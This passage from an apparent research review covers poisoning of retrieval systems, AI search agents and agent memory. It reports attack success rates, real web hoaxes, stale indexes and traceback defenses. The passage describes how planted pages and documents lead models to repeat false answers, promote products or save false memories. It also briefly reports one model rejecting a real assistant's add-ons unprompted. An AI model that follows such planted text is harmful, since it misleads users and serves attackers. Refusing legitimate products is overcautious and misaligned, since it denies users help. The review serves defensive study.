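Most of these experiments used small or old generators, and a more capable model might notice a forged correction. *DenialRAG* tested its own attack and four others on eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The table gives success rates for five of the eight models, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | Direct command | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
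|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks, and it followed the direct command on 99% of HotpotQA questions. GPT-5.5 did much better against most of the attacks, but the claimed update still succeeded on 76% of targets in Natural Questions, 91% in HotpotQA and 69% in MS MARCO. Outright denial succeeded on 44%, 44% and 31%, respectively.

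This is the clearest case of a model that resists contradiction but accepts a claimed update. However, it is only one model, and the two attacks differ in more than their argument. On GPT-4o the denial did slightly better than the update, and on DeepSeek-V4-flash the two did equally well.

The scoring may exaggerate some of these rates. *DenialRAG* counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response rejects it. This matters more for documents that name both answers, because responses to them are more likely to discuss both. Zou and colleagues found that the same scoring method gave an attack success rate of 97% on GPT-4, compared with 92% when human readers judged the responses. A similar error would leave CorruptRAG's success rate on GPT-5.5 well above 60%. OpenAI has since released newer models, and their resistance to these attacks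 could differ in either direction, as it did between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

### How much correct evidence it takes

Chang and colleagues tested whether a few more correct documents would outweigh a false one, as they would if a model followed the majority of its passages. They used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory. They made false documents by changing the answer in genuine ones, then made a second set with authority cues added. They mixed these with genuine documents at ratios of one, two or three correct documents to each false one.

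| Model and type of false document | 50% correct | 67% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 37.6% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5, with authority cues | 71.7% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 17.9% | 7.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o, with authority cues | 55.5% | 43.5% | 46.1% |

The plain false documents behaved much as voting would predict, and they almost stopped working against GPT-4o once three-quarters of the documents were correct. The documents with authority cues also lost some of their effect at first, but raising the share of correct documents from 67% to 75% made no further difference on GPT-4o. If a model treats one source as more authoritative than the rest, the number of sources that disagree should have little effect on its answer.

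Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added correct passages to what the model read. Attack success on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14% for the single PoisonedRAG text, but only from 97% to 80% for CorruptRAG. Retrieving more passages had even less effect on CorruptRAG, whose success rate was similar at every k from 5 to 30. The CorruptRAG document calls the correct answer outdated, which discredits every additional passage that gives that answer. Adding correct evidence therefore protects well against careless errors and crude forgeries, but much less against a document written to counter that evidence.

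Genuine context can also come from the user. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related conversation before the targeted question, AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. They suggest the conversation supplied evidence for the correct answer. Many people ask a chatbot several questions in a row, so single-question tests may overstate the risk to them.

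Each question in these experiments had only one attacker. A commercially valuable question might attract several, each promoting a different false answer, and they would lower one another's success rates. Suppose one attacker would succeed 82% of the time alone and another 65%. If the system gives a single answer, their success rates can't add up to more than 100% when they compete, so the combined rate must fall by at least 47 percentage points. This doesn't help the user if one false answer merely replaces another. But conflicting corrections might also make the model doubt both, and it could then give the correct answer more often.

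### Whether the extra documents are needed

If one poisoned document works this well, the other four in the original PoisonedRAG attack may have done little except push genuine passages out of the top five. A removal test from October 2026 supports this. Of 92 successful attacks where the model read five passages, 91 could be reproduced with one passage alone, so attacks rarely needed a true and a false passage together.

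The test shows that the model seldom pieced the false answer together from several sources. However, the model read each passage alone, so the test doesn't show that each would still have produced the false answer alongside four genuine ones. PoisonedRAG succeeds less often when it is cut to one text, which suggests that many would not have.

This result is mostly good news for anyone cleaning up after an attack, because there is usually an individual document to find. The exception would be an attack spread over several mild documents, each defensible on its own, that together lead the model to a false conclusion. Such attacks are rare among those built in the ordinary way, but that is little evidence of how well one would work if somebody built it deliberately.

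### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these results concern short factual questions with one correct answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The researchers chose the questions in advance, and the attacker knew the question and the false answer to promote. An attacker who wants to make a drug look unsafe faces a different problem, because users ask about it in many ways and a good answer takes several paragraphs.

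The exact wording of the question seems to matter less. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the targeted questions, AuthChain's success against GPT-4 rose from 86% to 91% on HotpotQA and fell from 75% to 74% on Natural Questions. When Zou and colleagues asked the model to judge whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, PoisonedRAG produced the wrong verdict 97% of the time. PoisonedRAG was less effective against an agent that could run several searches before answering, where five planted texts per question succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions targets and 52% of MS MARCO targets, compared with 97% and 91% in the basic system.

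The samples are also small. Most of the rates above come from 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of up to about ten points either way. For MONOLOGUE's 82% on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 88%. The system already got some of the targeted questions wrong, but that made little difference. MONOLOGUE succeeded on 79% of the 66 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack.

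## What one false page does on the open web

On the open web, a false page reaches an AI search tool only if a search engine indexes it and ranks it near the top for the tool's query, which the tool often words itself. The tool may then search again, which gives genuine pages more chances to contradict the false one. Most researchers skip the ranking step and insert a false page directly into a set of real results, because manipulating a live search engine could mislead ordinary users.

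### One unreliable site among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 300 harmless questions. For each question, a language model wrote one unreliable website, which the researchers added after the top five Google results. They added it only to the first search, so an agent that searched again saw results without it. The sites contained misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful advice or planted instructions.

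GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the intended harmful result 90.5% of the time when it answered from a single search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could choose to run up to three searches, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" setup that splits a question into parts and searches for each. Of all the combinations of model and setup, the attack succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlling its own searches, at 4.6%.

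Dong and colleagues kept only the test cases in which the false site had already misled a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and clean results had not, so the 90.5% doesn't mean that nine in ten false pages would work. But they didn't ask for persuasive sites or tailor them to each model, so a determined attacker could probably write more effective ones.

Warning the model about unreliable websites barely helped. Using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter roughly halved the attack's success rate, although it caught only 44.2% of the false sites. The model could often recognize a bad source when that was its only task, but it still relied on such sources when answering a question.

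Real search results contain poor sources even without an attacker. In a sample of 8,933 top-ranked results, Dong and colleagues classified 4.3% as content farms or similar sites. They also put 1,000 health questions to Qwen3-8B, with and without search. Turning search on changed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of the questions, often toward accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

### When an agent recommends the attacker's product

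In the SearchGEO tests reported in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured a narrower outcome, counting an attack as successful only if the agent recommended a particular product or service that the false pages promoted. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and ran each one with clean results and under six kinds of attack, for a total of 308 cases per model across 13 models. The false pages replaced either the top result or the top three in a list of ten.

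| Attack | False pages | Average success, 13 models | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False claim only in the search snippet | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Page posing as an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Pages that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
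| Pages that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The six attacks had an average success rate of 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product. These rates are much lower than the 90.5% above, but the two studies used different models and questions, and Chen and colleagues did not select questions on which the attack had already worked.

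When a page posing as an institution failed to win a recommendation, it still moved the answer substantially toward the attacker's claim 9.6% of the time. The figure was about 2.5% for hidden instructions, which almost never worked, so some of the 9.6% is probably ordinary variation between answers.

A model can also resist false pages because it rejects real products too. Chen and colleagues asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, and planted three pages recommending an add-on that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install the fake add-on in all ten cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But without the planted pages, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of the ten cases.

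These findings assume that the attacker's page is already at the top of the search results. GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the false pages and judged the answers, although a sample of its judgments all matched those of a Claude model.

### Dilution by repeated search

An agent that searches repeatedly can dilute a single false page. Suppose each search returns five results. After one search, one false page is 20% of what the agent has seen. If the agent runs nine searches and the page appears only in the first, its share falls to 1 in 45, or about 2%. Publishing nine pages that all match the first query doesn't help the attacker much, because at most five of them fit in the results and the other eight searches return none. If one false page appears in every search, the share stays at 20%.

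With an attack called Breadcrumbing, agents often diluted the effect of a single false page, but the attack did significantly better when its designers added one coordinated entry to the results of every query. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that researchers should measure an attacker's power by the number of false entries per search round, rather than by the total.

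To test how much extra searching helps, Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a budget of three, six or nine searches and either let it stop early or forced it to use them all. The table shows how often the false site succeeded.

| Setup | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search tool, model decides when to stop | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Ordinary search tool, all searches forced | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
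| Deep research, model decides when to stop | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, all searches forced | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

With the ordinary search tool, a larger search budget made no difference unless the researchers forced the model to use the extra searches. Even with nine forced searches, one false site among dozens of real results succeeded more than a third of the time. Adding real results therefore reduces the risk, but by much less than the false page's share of the results would suggest.

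Agents may also fail to search more when they need to. For *The Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built imitation webs of thousands of invented articles and placed one false article at the top of the first search. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, yet its average number of searches and page reads rose only from 6.45 to 6.61. People who attempted a sample of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The test is harsher than most real searches, since the models couldn't check invented events against their training and 43% of the sites had low credibility by design.

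More searching doesn't explain why some models resist better than others. In the SearchGEO tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and endorsed the attacker's product 9.1% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and endorsed it 0.8% of the time, perhaps because it relied more on what it had learned in training.

Several false pages that seem independent can partly overcome dilution. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two apparently unrelated pages and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference, and neither did moving three false pages from the top of the results to the middle or bottom.

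Follow-up searches can help the attacker. Luo and colleagues built a small test web with fictional products and planted three pages that called a mediocre product the best. The agents read and cited these pages in nearly every run, but picked the product in none of 100 runs on well-covered topics and in 6 of 100 on thinly covered ones. The researchers then planted three different pages built around a fictional quality measure on which the product supposedly excelled. The agents picked it in 16 runs on well-covered topics and 28 on thinly covered ones. In most runs they searched for the invented measure by name, and only the attacker's pages discussed it. *FORGE* (2026) describes a similar attack on research agents, in which documents read early influence what the agent investigates next.

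### Getting a page found

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent finds a new page on the live web without help. They published harmless help pages for 56 office tasks and let a coding agent search with Bing. The agent found the right page for 46 tasks and followed it for 43. For the ten tasks where it didn't find the page, similarly titled pages ranked higher. The researchers knew the tasks in advance and the advice was correct, so this is a generous estimate for a false page about a popular subject.

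Another route is to edit a page that already ranks well. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examines comments on sites such as Reddit, where the same discussion can appear in the results for many related questions. The study defines a page's recurrence as the share of questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves it:

recurrence = questions that retrieve the page ÷ all questions tested on the topic

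A comment on a page that appears in the search results for many questions can affect many answers without closely matching any one question. Luo and colleagues report in their summary that an edit of about 13 words reached three open-source research agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and that 38% to 51% of the agents' reports cited the edited page. The researchers simulated the edits rather than posting them, and reports that cite the page don't always repeat the planted claim.

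Attempts on the live web can also fail. Southern (October 2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers had posted invented material on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited one made-up concept within a week, but most other topics had no such success.

This matters when reading about individual hoaxes, because people rarely publicize the ones that fail. The three cases below had no controls, and each concerned a subject with little or no competing evidence. The chatbots' answers also don't reliably show whether a claim came from a live search or from training. Even a correct answer doesn't show that a chatbot rejected the false page, since it may never have encountered it. To avoid this problem, *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) keeps an exact record of the evidence each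 model received.

### A hot-dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published one article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, based on a South Dakota contest he had invented. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he recounts in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

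The subject made this easy because few people were likely to ask about it. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that search interest in it was a flat line.

The hoax began as a one-page attack, but the claim spread when Germain's BBC article repeated it to debunk it and other sites wrote about it. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page that put her first in a later contest, but a chatbot still named Germain. In Pierre-Louis's interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that the extra coverage had strengthened his position in search results. If so, debunking a false claim can help it outrank a newer one.

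It is unclear when the effect ended, or whether any one event ended it. The Donut reported on 24 February that the trick still worked on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. A day later, an anonymous commenter on Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*, posted an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that called Germain's article deliberately fake. That is weak evidence of a correction, because nobody had reported Grok repeating the claim beforehand. Germain had also invented a ranking of hula-hooping traffic police, and Google's AI Overview repeated it when Pierre-Louis searched for it during the interview.

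Claude's apparent resistance is equally hard to interpret. It may have recognized a joke, or it may not have found the page.

Criminals may already be using similar methods. The FBI alleges that a man in Oregon used false AI Overviews to pass himself off as a professional football player, and that he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*).

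### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted before peer review) about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team thanked colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated in at least one that the paper was made up.

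By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "relatively rare" and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the condition. Some of these answers were responses to questions about discolored eyelids that didn't mention the disease, so the four documents affected more than searches for the invented name.

The team wanted to show how false information passes through training data, but the speed of the result suggests that live search played a part. Models usually take months to train and release, while these answers appeared within weeks or months of publication. This case can't show how much of the effect came from training data and how much from live search, or how much any one of the four documents contributed.

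The preprint server has since removed both papers, but the April 2024 answers don't show how long the effect lasted or whether the removal ended it. By then other scientists had cited the preprints, spreading the claim beyond the original documents. Later articles about the experiment named the disease and explained that it was fake, so a chatbot could change its answer even if the original papers were still online.

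### A card-game championship and the survival of false edits

In a 2026 post on his website, Stoner describes falsely presenting himself as world champion of the card game 6 Nimmt!, which has no world championship that he knows of. He bought a domain for about $12, published a press release there claiming he had won, and cited the release in a paragraph he added to the game's Wikipedia article. This took about twenty minutes. When he asked several chatbots who the champion was, they named him.

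Two documents were enough, an encyclopedia article and the press release on which it was entirely based. A chatbot that found both would see what looked like two sources in agreement. That appearance may have helped, since in SearchGEO a second, apparently independent page raised the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash by 16 percentage points.

The Wikipedia paragraph went up in early 2025 and stayed until someone removed it, minutes after Stoner published his account in 2026. He did not track the chatbots' answers over that whole period, so his account doesn't show how long they were affected. False answers could also have continued after the paragraph was removed, through cached copies or models trained on the old article.

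One surviving edit can't show how long false Wikipedia edits usually last. Editors may remove most of them within minutes, and few people would write about those. The typical lifetime could also be a poor guide to the total harm. Suppose editors remove 99 false edits after one day each and miss another for 400 days. The typical edit lasts a day, but the missed one accounts for 400 of the 499 days of exposure, or about 80%.

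That edit would do most of the harm only if people asked about its subject as often as they asked about the others. Editors probably miss false claims most often in articles that few people read, and few people are likely to ask chatbots about the subjects of those articles.

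## How long poison stays in a document store after discovery

Deleting a poisoned document from a private document store isn't enough, because the chunks and embeddings that the system made from it can remain. Cleaning up should still be easier than removing a false paragraph from Wikipedia, because the store's operator controls all the copies. Wikipedia's editors can delete the paragraph in minutes, but they can't delete the copies that search engines and chatbots have made of it.

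### From entry to the last copy

The "days active" in the earlier formula run from the day a poisoned document becomes searchable until the last copy derived from it disappears. In between, the retriever returns the document for the first time, somebody discovers it, and then somebody deletes it at the source.

Experiments cover some of these stages better than others. Attack researchers usually plant the document and ask the targeted question straight away, which measures the chance of retrieval but not the wait before a real user asks. Experiments on tracing poison start after a user has reported a wrong answer, so they don't measure how long the report takes to arrive.

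That wait could easily be the longest stage. People mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they are unlikely to notice a false one. Stoner's Wikipedia paragraph, for example, stayed up until he revealed it himself.

A system that checks passages as the retriever returns them can delete poisoned ones as soon as it detects them. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, describe a military control system with a store of 60 policy rules. The system checks each rule it retrieves and permanently deletes any that look anomalous. The checks add only 7 milliseconds per mission. However, a false alarm deletes a genuine rule, and a poisoned rule that passes the check stays in the store.

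### Copies that outlive the source

A document store can keep returning poisoned text after someone revokes it. Eric (2026) showed this in a small public test from August 2026, described in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language blog post on data poisoning. He built a store around one refund policy. The approved version gave customers 30 days to ask for a refund, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. After he revoked the edit, all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version. They retrieved the 30-day version again only after he rebuilt the index.

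The setup guaranteed this result, because the index held one version of the policy and only a rebuild could change it. The test shows how an administrator could see that a document was gone while the model was still reading it, but it doesn't measure how long real indexes stay out of date. Eric lists several ordinary causes of outdated indexes, including failed rebuild jobs, blocked queues and incomplete deletions.

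Suppose a system adds and removes documents only when it rebuilds its index, once a week. A document that enters at one rebuild can only leave at another, so it stays searchable for a whole number of weeks. The invented document described earlier caused 11.4 wrong answers a day. If staff delete it at the source after 30 days, it stays in the index until day 35 and causes another 57 wrong answers. If they delete it within an hour, it still stays for the full week and causes about 80. An immediate rebuild would keep the total below one, so quick discovery helps little here unless staff can also force a rebuild.

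Cached answers can outlast a complete rebuild. Some systems save their answers to common questions and reuse them without searching again, so a false answer remains until it expires or somebody clears it. This is most likely to affect popular questions, where a false answer reaches the most people.

If staff delete individual chunks instead of the whole document, the false sentence may survive in an overlapping chunk. This usually happens when the overlap is as large as the default in OpenAI's search service. If staff delete every chunk from the index but leave the source document in place, the next rebuild will restore the poison.

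Summaries are harder to clean because they mix material from several documents. Graph-based systems such as LightRAG also mix sources when they merge statements about a person or company into one description. To remove a false claim from the merged text, the system has to rewrite that text from the remaining sources.

An attacker can also hide a false record inside a genuine one. *False RAG Entry Injection*, in MITRE D3FEND's public catalog of security techniques, describes text that the model treats as a separate search result, although the store holds it as part of a regular entry. Monitoring tools can miss the false record, and because it has no entry of its own, staff can remove it only by editing or deleting the document that contains it. The attacker may also be able to give the false record its own title, author and date, which wouldn't appear in the store's real metadata.

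Some systems index their own answers, for example by saving a chatbot's reply in a support ticket that later becomes searchable. If the reply repeats a false claim from a poisoned document, the store gains a second document containing that claim, which remains after the first is deleted. Poison can then spread through a document store much as it does through agent memory. Operators can limit this by keeping model-written text out of the index, or by recording which passages each answer came from so that they can later find the answers that drew on a poisoned document.

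### Finding the text behind a wrong answer

The simplest way to test whether a passage caused a wrong answer is to remove it and ask again. Dahal and Xiong (2026) use this test as a control in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They remove the poisoned passages, keep the others in the same order without adding replacements, and check whether the false answer disappears.

An operator who doesn't know which passages are poisoned could remove each in turn and rerun the query, which takes five reruns for five passages. This suits a one-document attack. If several passages support the same false answer, however, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the test may miss them all. That may be why AttriBoT, a fast approximation of this test, classified only 53% to 69% of texts correctly in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which tested it against attacks with five planted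 texts per question. The paper's own explanation is that AttriBoT relies on a single measure of influence.

Three other methods specifically target poisoned stores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RAGForensics in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and much the same team followed it with RAGOrigin in *Who Taught the Lie?*. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced TRACE, which can start without a user complaint, in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*. The table shows results from each method's own paper for attacks that plant five texts per question. The RAGOrigin and RAGForensics rows cover attacks that promote a false answer.

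| Method | Starts from | Identifies | Poison missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A reported wrong answer | Guilty texts | 0–3.2% of planted texts | 0.4–2.7% of genuine texts checked |
| RAGOrigin | A reported wrong answer | Guilty texts | Under 1% of planted texts | 0–3% of genuine texts checked |
| TRACE, balanced setting | Any set of retrieved texts | The attacker's likely answer | 12% of poisoned sets | 13% of clean sets |

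### RAGForensics

RAGForensics needs the user's question, the wrong answer and permission to search the store, but no access to the internals of the retriever or the model. It retrieves the top five texts and uses a language model to judge separately whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside any texts that do and searches again, moving lower-ranked texts up, until it has found five texts that don't.

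With one poisoned document, this could take as few as six judgments, one for the poisoned text and five for the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 5 to 40 poisoned texts per question, so its accuracy on a single one is unknown. It should still work fairly well, because it judges each text separately and doesn't rely on patterns across texts.

One-document attacks differ in their content because they often name the correct answer in order to dismiss it. To test deliberate evasion, the researchers inserted the correct answer into their planted texts, and RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of them. This is encouraging, but including the correct answer is different from calling it outdated, as a one-document attack might.

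RAGForensics is much weaker against documents that make a system refuse to answer. When Zhang and colleagues retested it in the RAGOrigin paper, it missed 61% of these blocker documents on Natural Questions, and the attack still worked on 68% of questions after they deleted the texts it had flagged. In one example, the judging model classified a blocker as a restatement of the question and the refusal as a standard disclaimer. A refusal makes no factual claim, so the judging model has little to compare with the text.

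### RAGOrigin

RAGOrigin starts from the same complaint but scores the texts instead of asking a model to judge them. It first ranks the store by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer, stopping when half the groups tested have failed to reproduce it. If a single poisoned document is in the top five, the first group should reproduce the wrong answer and the second should not, which leaves ten texts to examine out of perhaps millions.

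Each text u then gets three scores. ES(u) is the similarity between its embedding and the question's. SC(u) measures how well a small language model can predict the question's wording after reading the text, and GC(u) measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and combines them:

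RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

Finally, a clustering algorithm called k-means splits the texts into two groups by score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

The clustering needs genuine texts for contrast. When the researchers limited the search to the top five texts, RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the planted ones, presumably because all five were often planted and the algorithm had to split them anyway. A single poisoned document avoids this problem but creates another, because the clustering must put it in a group by itself. Suppose it scores 2, a genuine passage that closely matches the question scores 1, and the other eight score about −0.4. K-means will group the first two together, and the operator will delete the genuine passage along with the poisoned one. The main tests used five planted texts per question and another used 5 to 50, so they don't show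 how often this would happen with only one.

Tracing one complaint took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Accuracy hardly changed in a store of 16.7 million texts, or when the researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the wrong answer but before the trace. The poisoned text was still in the store in that last test. If somebody had already deleted it, a search couldn't find it, and the operator would need a log of what the model had read.

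K-means always produces a higher-scoring group, even when poison didn't cause the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest first asking the model the question without any retrieved texts. If it gives the same wrong answer, the error probably comes from its training. This check recognized 97% of the errors they collected from unattacked systems.

Dishonest complaints are a more serious problem. An attacker can report a correct answer as wrong, and the method will then flag the genuine documents that support that answer. If the operator deletes flagged documents automatically, anyone who can use the feedback button can remove documents without permission to edit the store. The researchers recommend that a person review each case.

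RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flag whole texts, which is a problem when only part of a genuine document has been poisoned. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces a wrong answer to specific characters in a passage. This could help staff cut out a nested record or a short malicious edit and keep the rest, though the method doesn't remove anything itself.

### TRACE

TRACE could shorten the time to discovery because it can run before the model answers. It looks for words that have an unusually strong effect on the model in several retrieved texts. For each text, it measures how much a small change to each token's embedding would affect the probability that the model begins a confident answer. It keeps the most influential tokens, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and looks for phrases that recur across texts. It then repeats the measurement with each recurring phrase as the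 expected answer. If influential words recur again, it raises an alarm.

TRACE requires access to the model's gradients, so it can't be used with most commercial models. In a comparison on three small open models, it took about one second per question on two and nine on the third, and was faster than RAGForensics on all three.

TRACE is poorly suited to one-document attacks. Even at a sensitive setting, it requires a phrase to recur in at least three of the five retrieved texts, and a lone false document can't do that unless genuine texts repeat its claim. Chen and colleagues say the method hasn't been validated for single-document poisoning. They argue that an attacker who plants few documents also succeeds less often, but CorruptRAG and MONOLOGUE often succeeded with one.

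TRACE can flag the correct answer as suspicious, because genuine texts often agree. The researchers assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm 39% of the time. In most of those cases it flagged the correct answer. An operator who acted on such an alarm could delete genuine texts that contradict a false document and leave the false document in place.

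False alarms would also far outnumber correct detections. If a system receives 10,000 questions a day and 10 of them retrieve a poisoned set, TRACE's balanced setting would catch about 9 and raise roughly 1,300 false alarms. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen before a more careful check.

### Getting the correct answer back

Deleting the poisoned texts stops the false answer more reliably than it restores the correct one. After Zhang and colleagues removed everything that RAGForensics had flagged, the system gave the attacker's answer to at most 12% of questions, but it gave the correct answer to only 40% to 84%. The rest presumably got a different wrong answer or none. The attack had worked on all of these questions, so the genuine evidence for them may have been unusually thin.

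The researchers then added a text with the correct answer for each question, marked it with a label, and instructed the model to prefer labeled texts. Accuracy rose to between 96% and 100%. The repair requires somebody to know the correct answer. It also requires keeping the label secret or blocking it in incoming documents, because an attacker could otherwise put the same label on the next false document.

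## How a document gets written into an agent's memory

An attacker can poison an agent's memory by getting the agent to read a poisoned document. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a marketing page, and text on the page leads the assistant to save a note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. Weeks later, the user asks for help with a shopping list, and the assistant recommends that brand.

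### Three events in a row

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into three events. The agent has to store the false content while reading the document, retrieve it in a later session, and act on it there. If any of these fails, the whole attack fails, so

**end-to-end rate = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if stored and retrieved)**

For example, the researchers showed 100 poisoned documents to an assistant running on GPT-5.5, and it stored the false memory every time. When the user later raised a related subject, the system retrieved 95 of the 100 memories, and 58 of those 95 affected the conversation:

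1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 = 0.58

Once a poisoned document is in a document store, the attack only has to meet the last two conditions. An attack on an agent's memory must also get the content written to memory, and attackers have found several ways to do this.

### What earlier attackers needed

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes an attack on three agents that relies on an optimized trigger phrase to get the poisoned entries retrieved. As Dash and colleagues point out, the attack assumes direct access to the agent's memory, which an outsider rarely has.

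In the MINJA attack, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), an attacker with only a regular user's access poisons an agent's memory through ordinary queries. MINJA got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in more than 70% of attacks on most datasets. However, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these results came largely from idealized settings. MINJA also works only on agents whose users share a memory.

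*MemoryGraft* (2025) uses files that the agent reads, such as a software project's README. The attacker needs permission to edit the file but never has to interact with the agent. The file contains fake records of successful past tasks, which the agent saves and later imitates when it gets a similar task. *InjecMEM* (2026) needs only one interaction to steer later answers toward a preset output, and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) also aims to keep the user from noticing.

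Some of these attacks would fail against ordinary memory software. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack through web pages worked only if the agent saved the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would prevent it. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that many systems also discard unimportant text before saving.

### How often assistants save a false memory

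Pulipaka and colleagues allowed their attacker only to add text to something the user would ask the assistant to read. The attacker had no access to the model, the memory or the later conversation. The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a genuine document and a false memory to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code.

In 500 pairs, the false memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details and was meant to change the assistant's answers. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads exported files. A language model searched for one wording that would work across many documents, and another model judged whether each saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

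The table shows how often each system saved the false memory. In some tests the model decided what to save, and in others a separate memory manager did.

| Model | Behavior, model saves | Behavior, manager saves | Agent action, model saves | Agent action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
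| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The near-perfect rates depend on how the attacker words the text. With an older and simpler attack, GPT-5.5 saved only 4.2% of the false memories about behavior, although Kimi-K2.6 still saved 62.8%. In a separate test of 20 wordings, GPT-5.4 saved the memory 97.5% of the time when the text included an explicit request to do so, but only 8.3% of the time when the text just implied the claim. The successful versions therefore contain a recognizable instruction that a filter could look for.

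Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 13 of the 200 agent-action memories (6.5%). The paper also reports 15 successes, which matches its count of cases where at least one version of the attack worked.

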